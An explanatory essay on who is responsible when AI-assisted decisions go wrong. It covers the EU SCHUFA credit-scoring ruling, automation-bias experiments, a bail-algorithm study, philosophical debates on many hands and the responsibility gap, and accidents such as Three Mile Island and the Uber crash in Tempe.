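Whether following advice hands over the decision depends on what the advice covers and how much is left to decide after accepting it. A minister who accepts a geologist's estimate of earthquake risk still has to choose between evacuating a town and reinforcing its buildings. If he accepts her recommendation to evacuate merely because she made it, he lets her make that choice too. The same happens if an organisation fixes its response in advance, for example by refusing every applicant whose score is too low. Nobody then makes a choice when an application arrives, because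 whoever adopted the rule made it earlier and someone else supplies the score that triggers it.

### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells businesses scores of how likely people are to make their payments. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) reports that SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent. It described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

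OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do anything more. She challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's highest court. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. OQ would have stronger rights to an explanation from SCHUFA only if SCHUFA itself, and not just the lender, had made such a decision.

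In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the conditions of Article 22 in turn. It held that the word "decision" was broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, which easily satisfied the condition of automated processing. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". It concluded that a credit agency that produces a score automatically is already making an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

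SCHUFA's defence was accurate about who signed the contracts. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, reports that a bank employee made the final refusal. She adds that companies had generally believed such a human step kept them outside Article 22.

If the Court had accepted the defence that the score was only a preparatory act, SCHUFA would not have made a decision, and OQ could not have demanded "meaningful information about the logic involved" from it. She might have had a right to that information from the bank, but the bank generally would not have had it. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating SCHUFA's production of the score as a decision in its own right.

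As a result, such scoring is unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the German law on scoring was a valid authorisation.

The ruling does not clear the bank, which still refused the loan. The Court's reasoning leaves room for both organisations to have made a decision. The Court interpreted a right in data protection law in light of that right's purpose. It did not consider who was morally to blame, or who would owe damages if the data were wrong.

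Genicot welcomes the ruling but finds it difficult to apply, because whether a score counts as a decision seems to depend on what the buyer does with it. One bank might refuse everyone below a cutoff, while another gives the same score little weight. SCHUFA must give people some of the required information before it processes their data, when it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the buyer plans to use them.

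In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used to reach her result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. After SCHUFA, an agency could no longer argue that the bank had made the decision, and this ruling limits how far it can rely on secrecy instead.

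The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Unlike the SCHUFA ruling, the UK test depends mainly on what the human contributed. The Act does not specify how often that person must depart from the automated output.

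### Why the follow rate is not enough

Counting how often people follow advice can be a misleading way to measure deference. Suppose two offices use different fraud tools. In each office, staff receive 1,000 flags recommending suspension, follow 980 and override 20.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Flags followed | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 20 |
| Overrides that corrected a wrong flag | 10 | 20 |
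| Overrides that rejected a correct flag | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong flags that staff followed | 90 | 0 |
| Mistakes after human review | 100 | 0 |

Both offices have a follow rate of 98 per cent. The second office's staff found every mistake their tool made, and they followed the other 980 flags because those flags were correct. The first office's staff missed nine in ten mistakes and introduced as many as they removed, so the office ended up with 100 mistakes, the same number it would have had without any review.

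The first office's staff still did better than chance. Their 20 overrides caught ten wrong flags, while 20 chosen at random would have caught about two. But more than half of the overrides had to be right to reduce the total number of mistakes, and only half were. The staff prevented ten honest people's payments from being stopped but let ten fraudulent claims through, which may still have been worthwhile if stopping an honest person's money is much worse than paying a fraudulent claim.

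A high follow rate may be good enough evidence for the Court's purpose in SCHUFA. A claimant in either office needs to know how the score was produced, because it nearly always determines what happens to her. The rate is much weaker evidence of whether the staff exercised any judgement, which is what matters for the British test and for deciding how far a caseworker is responsible for the result.

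Finding that out requires knowing which flags were wrong, and preferably what the staff thought before they saw them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a measure from an earlier review that counts the cases in which wrong advice changed a correct first judgement. The benefits agency could hide the score on a sample of claims until the caseworker had recorded a view, and later establish the facts of each claim.

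### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output when other available information shows that it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, but they still got most of these cases wrong.

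The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how radiologists react to advice they believe comes from an AI system.

Training in AI does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, 44 doctors diagnosed cases with recommendations from a language model. The half given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and the half given some flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial was small, but the estimate is fairly precise.

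The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion labelled as coming from AI if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The caseworker's daily target likewise discourages corrections that take extra work.

These experiments show the harm bad advice does, but to judge whether people defer too much, we also need to know how much good advice helps them. Suppose a correct suggestion raised an inexperienced radiologist's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent, and a wrong one cut it to 20 per cent. The suggestions would improve her accuracy overall as long as fewer than one in five was wrong, since four gains of 15 points balance one loss of 60. A person who strictly followed Raz's advice would also accept every wrong suggestion, but could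 still be more accurate than a colleague who questioned the machine's suggestions.

There is evidence that people use good advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect AI advice less often than the public (3.9 per cent against 9.0 per cent), but they were no less reluctant to follow correct advice.

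The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors who had access to it gained almost nothing from its greater accuracy.

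Ordinary clinical work may also differ from an experiment with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's text into their notes on a large scale, but it is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a serious error.

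### When judges overrule the algorithm

The strongest evidence for following the tool comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases in which 62 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial, in a large mid-Atlantic US city from 2016 to 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for being arrested again, and a recommendation to release or detain. They could depart from the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They detained about 12 per cent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

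A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases riskier people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants arrested at the same time to judges more or less at random, so that judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so misconduct among those defendants is a good guide to what the whole group would have done. The researchers used the pattern across all the judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone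 in the group had been released.

They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent relative to the average rate. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the people the judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released, which suggests that the judges tended to detain the wrong people.

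The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, as in the two-office example. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, but years of experience made no clear difference.

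The comparison assumes that judges should aim only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests at a given release rate. The law in this city required this, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent offences or weighted offences by their social cost. Judges may pursue several aims at sentencing, so a similar finding there would be harder to interpret. New arrests also depend partly on where police look, which affects both the measure of misconduct and the algorithm.

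### Accuracy and ownership of the decision

The automation-bias experiments suggest that people should examine advice more critically, whereas the bail study suggests that most judges would do better to follow it. These findings are compatible because people can be poor both at noticing when a tool is wrong and at choosing when to overrule it. The first office in the example has both problems.

This creates a conflict between making accurate decisions and having someone who answers for them. If the city required its judges to follow the algorithm, there would probably be less misconduct for the same number of releases. But a defendant who asked why he was in jail would learn only that his score was 6. The judge could describe the scoring system, but she would have formed no view of him that she could defend. If the city leaves judges free to depart from the recommendation, a particular judge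 makes each decision for her own reasons, which will often be bad. The city's judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which seldom lasted five minutes, so even their discretion did not guarantee the defendant much chance to be heard.

Letting only the best judges override the algorithm is impractical because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them. Restricting the grounds for overriding is more practical. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to focus on the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as a defendant's finances when setting bail. A rule could allow overrides only for a short list of such facts and require the judge to record which one she relied on.

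The officials who adopted that rule would be responsible for the ordinary cases, including the mistakes they could foresee, and the judge would be responsible for the exceptions. A judge who had a strong doubt about a defendant, for a reason not on the list, would still be uncomfortable. She would have to sign an order she thought was wrong, knowing that the algorithm had been the better guide in most of her colleagues' cases and probably in her own.

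## Many contributors and the claim that no one is responsible

If the home-care worker complains to anyone who helped stop her benefit, that person can truthfully reply that it would not have stopped without the others. This can make it seem that nobody is responsible.

Two different arguments lead to the conclusion that no one is responsible. The first, the problem of many hands, is that so many people contributed to an outcome that it is difficult to find anyone responsible for it. The second, the argument for a responsibility gap, is that a machine that learns can behave in ways no human could foresee or control, so it would supposedly be unfair to hold any human responsible for the harm it causes.

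Writers on AI often treat the responsibility gap and the problem of many hands as the same thing. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), a paper about people who turn to chatbots for advice, explains the gap by saying that outcomes result from an interaction of data, algorithms, configuration and use, with no single agent behind them. That describes the problem of many hands, which doesn't require a machine. A hundred clerks with paper files can cause a disaster that nobody seems to be responsible for. And if the gap argument is right, a man who builds a learning robot alone may not be responsible for what it does, even though no one else was involved. Better records might solve the clerks' problem, but they wouldn't make the robot more predictable.

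### Thompson on many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and rejected the two usual ways of dealing with it.

On the hierarchical view, the person highest in the chain of authority is responsible. Thompson objects that superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, an anonymous student summary of his article. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that a political leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for others who are responsible often stops there. If the director of the benefits agency took responsibility on television, reporters might never learn that the analyst had known the trial result.

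The collective answer is that the whole organisation is responsible. Thompson objects that this blames all its members equally or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. The analyst would be in the same position as the agency's receptionist, and a colleague who had protested against the threshold would get no credit. Individuals also suffer many of the consequences when an organisation is punished, and individual officials have to carry out the reforms. Thompson does not object to fining an organisation or making it pay compensation, provided the inquiry doesn't end there.

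Thompson's own answer is to ask about each person separately. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) treats people as responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These conditions are familiar, and Thompson's contribution is to show how organisations make certain excuses sound better than they are.

One excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an office, because staff are interchangeable. Any of the caseworker's colleagues would probably have signed. But each of them could offer the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible for the signature, even though one of them signed. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had there been no other act sufficient to produce it. The caseworker's signature meets this test because,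 without colleagues who would have signed instead, the suspension would have depended on it.

Ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be responsible for a particular mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The director could not have predicted what would happen to one home-care worker, but any competent manager would expect staff with ten minutes for each file to skip checks.

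When officials say "I had no choice", they usually mean that they did not choose their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The caseworker could sign quickly or miss his target. His position makes him less blameworthy, but he still made a choice, and his options were fairly mild compared with the captain's.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps no one person caused all the environmental harm from a large oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. It is similarly hard to say who caused the claimant's rent arrears, but much easier to say who set the threshold at 70 and who decided that suspension should come before investigation.

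We can judge one official more responsible than another without dividing responsibility into shares. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, contrasts this with the law, where degrees of fault may correspond to shares of compensation. If the agency and the supplier split a bill of £900, one pays less when the other pays more. Blame isn't divided this way, so discovering that the supplier had hidden some of the tool's errors would not make the analyst any less blameworthy for ignoring the errors the trial had found.

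Thompson's recent examples, which don't involve AI, include the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have broken it up. In its report, the commission complained that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled", so readers cannot tell who should have shared the information or pooled the analysis. Thompson thinks this weakened the commission's proposals, because reformers cannot redesign a job without knowing what the person in it failed to do, and why. Simple computer systems can produce the same confusion, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated many welfare debts by averaging.

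### Whether anything is left over

Thompson accepts that his method has a limit, because the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis may be far out of proportion to any individual's wrongdoing, even after an inquiry has judged everyone fairly. He therefore also asks who could have corrected the organisation's defective structure and failed to do so. Since many people will usually have shaped that structure too, he proposes appointing named overseers to monitor and correct it in future. He admits that this involves still more people, but their duties would be clearer.

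The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and claims that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, which is known as a "problem of no hands". Suppose three managers must decide whether to buy the fraud tool. Under the agency's rules, they hold separate votes on whether it is accurate, lawful and affordable, and the agency buys it if a majority votes yes on each.

| | Accurate? | Lawful? | Affordable? | Should we buy it? |
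|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | The agency buys it |

Every manager thinks the agency should not buy the tool, yet their votes commit the agency to buying it. Each can truthfully say afterwards that he or she was against the purchase.

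But anyone in the room could have noticed that all three opposed the purchase and could have asked for a vote on it. Each manager can answer for not doing so, and whoever wrote the rules can answer for leaving out a final vote. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue more generally that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. That seems right about this panel, though some members of a much larger body might have had no realistic way to object.

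### Computers, rule books and supply chains

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates them for machine learning.

The barrier of many hands arises because companies write software in teams, combine it with other people's programs and run it on someone else's hardware. Machine learning adds people who choose the data, define the task, compare the trained models and monitor the selected one. They may also start from a model that another company trained, which had many contributors of its own. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through these contributions as a technical challenge that people can meet.

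The second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that no one is responsible for. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector expected to be 94 per cent accurate. Its developers can dismiss individual mistakes as expected, and if accuracy later falls well below that figure, they can blame a bug. But a known error rate is a reason to prepare for errors. The analyst at the benefits agency knew the trial result and could have asked for a check before anyone lost money.

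People also use computers as scapegoats, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Her last barrier, "ownership without liability", is the software industry's practice of keeping the rights to a program while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of use. All of these barriers can arise without machine learning. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies them to a 1980s radiation therapy machine whose overdoses killed and injured patients.

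Dan Davies, a former investment bank analyst, describes another obstacle in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An "accountability sink" is an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that takes over a decision so that nobody appears responsible for it, and that keeps complaints from reaching anyone who could change the arrangement. Suppose the claimant rings the benefits agency and reaches an operator who can only read out the suspension policy. The operator isn't to blame, and the director never hears about the call. The claimant's difficulty is reaching the right person, however few people were involved. The director can remove the sink by giving the operator somewhere to send complaints, and is responsible if she knowingly leaves it in place.

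Companies that build AI from other companies' components can create a similar separation. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), David Widder and Dawn Nafus's 2023 interview study found that engineers take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. An earlier study of developers, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found that they left the main responsibility to users, however responsible they were about their own work. They also thought users lacked the technical skill to benefit from details of how the system worked. If the fraud tool's developers thought this way, they would be relying on the caseworker to catch their mistakes while seeing no point in telling him how. Such interviews are good evidence of how some developers understand their jobs, but developers can be wrong about who is responsible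 for a harm.

Users often lack the information they need. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers may keep a risk confidential, not know they have created one, or each build something that becomes risky only in combination. At the benefits agency, a tendency to misjudge irregular earnings would have done little damage if a caseworker had checked payslips before suspending anyone. It became serious when combined with the director's rule to suspend first. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, which is close to Thompson's approach.

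### Feeling less responsible

People in groups also tend to feel less responsible than they would alone, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording of a participant who seemed to be having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62 per cent among those who thought there was one other listener, and to 31 per cent among those who thought there were four.

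If five real listeners each had a 31 per cent chance of helping, independently of one another, the chance that none of them would help would be 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent. Someone would help about 84 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as a listener who thought he was alone. The four extra listeners would make the victim no safer, though an observer might expect them to make a large difference.

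The experiment shows what people do when they believe others are present, and suggests that they feel less need to act. Whether they are less responsible is a separate, philosophical question. Each student knew that someone was in trouble and could have gone for help, and the other listeners changed neither fact. A student who had heard someone say that an ambulance was coming would have had a good excuse for staying put. That excuse would come from what he had reason to believe, and the number of listeners would matter only as evidence for that belief.

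The analyst at the benefits agency assumed that caseworkers would ask for payslips in doubtful cases. The caseworker may have assumed that somebody had tested the score thoroughly. Neither assumption is absurd, but either person could have checked with a phone call. Both felt less responsible, which helps explain why neither did and may make us more sympathetic, but it doesn't show that they had nothing to answer for.

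Knowing about diffusion of responsibility may make managers more responsible for it. In another experiment, people who were emailed individually replied more often and more helpfully than those who were emailed as part of a group. If the director had sent the trial result to forty staff and asked "someone" to look into it, she could have foreseen that nobody might do so.

### The responsibility gap

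The argument for a responsibility gap could succeed even if everyone in the organisation felt fully responsible and kept perfect records. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its classic form, which has roughly these steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. This requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
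2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control its particular actions.
3. So neither the makers nor the operators are responsible for those actions.
4. Nobody else has enough control to be responsible for them either.
5. So no one is responsible.

The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. We all know how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias thinks this division of responsibility no longer works when a machine changes its own behaviour, because nobody can then say precisely what it will do.

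One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of a tall office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but cannot predict what the lifts will do on a given afternoon. Nor can it remove every error from a system that learns by trial and error without stopping it from learning. Matthias also imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and injures a child.

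Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. With a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights, she can only test the finished system and infer what it has learned. If the system keeps learning during use, the test results also go out of date. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thinks people must address the gap in responsibility through both morality and the law.

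### Objections to the gap

The first premise is too strong if it requires people to foresee the particular harm. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, but he knows that he is making a collision more likely. Matthias anticipates a similar objection in a footnote, where he says that a statistic, such as the proportion of lifts that run close to their optimum, is no guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help to settle who is responsible. We can't predict from it which lift will fail, but we often blame people for the risks they impose, and a statistic may be enough for them to know about those risks.

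Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a formal measure of this kind. They compare the probability of a bad outcome φ under a chosen policy a with its probability under an alternative a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)}

Suppose the agency would suspend 3 in 100 honest claimants with the fraud tool and 1 in 100 with its old procedure. The measure for adopting the tool is then 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, which Qi and colleagues would reduce somewhat if the tool saved money. The measure doesn't require anyone to have predicted the home-care worker's score. A drawback is that it would be zero if the tool made fewer mistakes overall than the old procedure, even if nearly all the remaining mistakes fell on people with irregular hours.

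The second premise may be true of a machine's particular actions, but people usually decide where to use the machine, what to let it do, how closely to watch it and when to switch it off. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning. A defender of the gap can reply that harm may follow even if all these decisions are reasonable. In that case perhaps nobody is at fault, but this also happens with machines that learn nothing. Matthias gives the example of an operator on Earth who loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, and he doesn't think anyone is responsible. Learning machines may make such cases more common, which would matter a great deal in practice, but they would not create a new kind of case.

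Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the conclusion look broader than it is. Legal liability doesn't always require fault, so the victim may not have to bear the loss even when no one is to blame.

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies. A critic might answer that our practices can adapt without anyone deserving blame for a particular harm. Even then, the claimant can demand that the agency explain the mistake and prevent it from happening again, which may matter more to her than blame.

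Maximilian Kiener argues that many people are responsible for harms caused by AI, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so many of them. This fits the benefits agency well, where several people had some of the relevant knowledge or control. On Kiener's view, Matthias's problem looks much like Thompson's, and a fair inquiry would try to distinguish what each person contributed instead of looking for the one who was really responsible.

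John Danaher thinks that gaps can exist and that some may be welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option fails someone with a strong claim, as when a doctor has one intensive-care bed and two patients who need it equally. Danaher suggests that delegating such choices to machines could spare people a heavy burden, provided we accept that nobody then carries full responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Even if this reasoning holds for the doctor, it does not defend the benefits agency. Nobody there faced a tragic choice, because payslips would have both protected the honest claimant and helped the agency to detect fraud.

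### When a human could have refused

The gap argument is much weaker when a person can refuse to do what the machine recommends. Matthias considers this possibility for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He says that an expert cannot check every diagnosis, because the system is meant for places without one, and that nobody would need such machines if an expert could supervise each one. This may be true of a remote clinic, but the benefits agency needs the tool to pick out suspicious claims from among a million, and its staff could still examine the few it selects. Even if nobody could have predicted the home-care worker's score of 83, her payments stopped only when the caseworker signed.

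The tool's behaviour was also reasonably predictable. The supplier warned about irregular earnings in the manual, and the analyst measured the tool's errors in a trial. Because the tool does not learn between updates, the trial remained a reasonable guide to its behaviour until the supplier changed the tool.

A formal right to refuse doesn't make the caseworker responsible for everything. Qi and colleagues hold the human responsible when the machine hands him a difficult case and he makes a mistake he would also have made alone. If he would have avoided the mistake without the machine, they assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the handoff mechanism. The distinction is sensible, but their scheme assumes that a human will decide a case from the machine as he would have decided it alone. The experiment with radiologists and wrong suggestions gives reason to doubt that. The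 AI also can't answer to the claimant for its share of the responsibility.

The caseworker's haste and ignorance do much to excuse him, but the director is still responsible because she largely caused them. She has more to explain if he had little real opportunity to refuse.

Suppose the director stops requiring a signature, lets the tool suspend payments itself, and keeps training it on new investigations. Nobody can then refuse a suspension, and after a few months nobody may know how the tool would score a home-care worker. This is about as close as the agency could come to Matthias's gap. But the director would be responsible for removing the only person who could refuse, and for keeping the rule that payments are suspended before an investigation. If she had arranged frequent checks and quick repayment, and an honest claimant still lost a week's money through an error that no reasonable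 test would have revealed, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the agency would still owe the claimant the money and an explanation.

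## Who is blamed when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

A thorough inquiry into the home-care worker's case would probably find the director more responsible than the caseworker. But people seldom wait for an inquiry before blaming someone, and the name on the suspension letter is the caseworker's. Some well-known accidents have followed this pattern. Researchers have also tested whether people blame someone more or less when a machine was involved, and the results at first seem to conflict.

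### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense. An organisation can create one unintentionally, just by giving someone the job of stepping in when the machine can't cope, because any failure will then look like that person's failure.

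One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's water supply. The reactor shut down and backup pumps started, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water in the system and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

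Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures. The operators did make serious mistakes, but they had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

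Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the computer's usual protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The cockpit's design made this mistake harder to correct. Each pilot had a control stick, and neither could feel what the other was doing with his. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake by lowering the nose, the warning started again.

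French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the crew got from the aircraft's systems. Airbus had begun replacing the tubes on this model but had not yet replaced them on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the investigators' report.

Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have only been watching, and pilots' flying skills decline when they seldom use them. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's.

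Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, its display showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians could have learned of the error only from patients who complained of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when little is known about the causes.

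She chose these cases to illustrate an idea and relied largely on American press coverage, so they can't show how often operators take blame that belongs to others. Calling someone a moral crumple zone also implies that the blame is misplaced, which we can know only by examining what the person did.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. Elish recounts that within days the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but he would not rule out charges against Vasquez.

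The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, with labels including vehicle and bicycle but never pedestrian. Each time, it ignored her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

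The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake at full strength when that could only soften the crash. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

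An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death too. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

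Uber had made such inattention more likely and more dangerous. About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors said they rarely watched the videos. The division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job as well as his own, although he had no experience in safety management.

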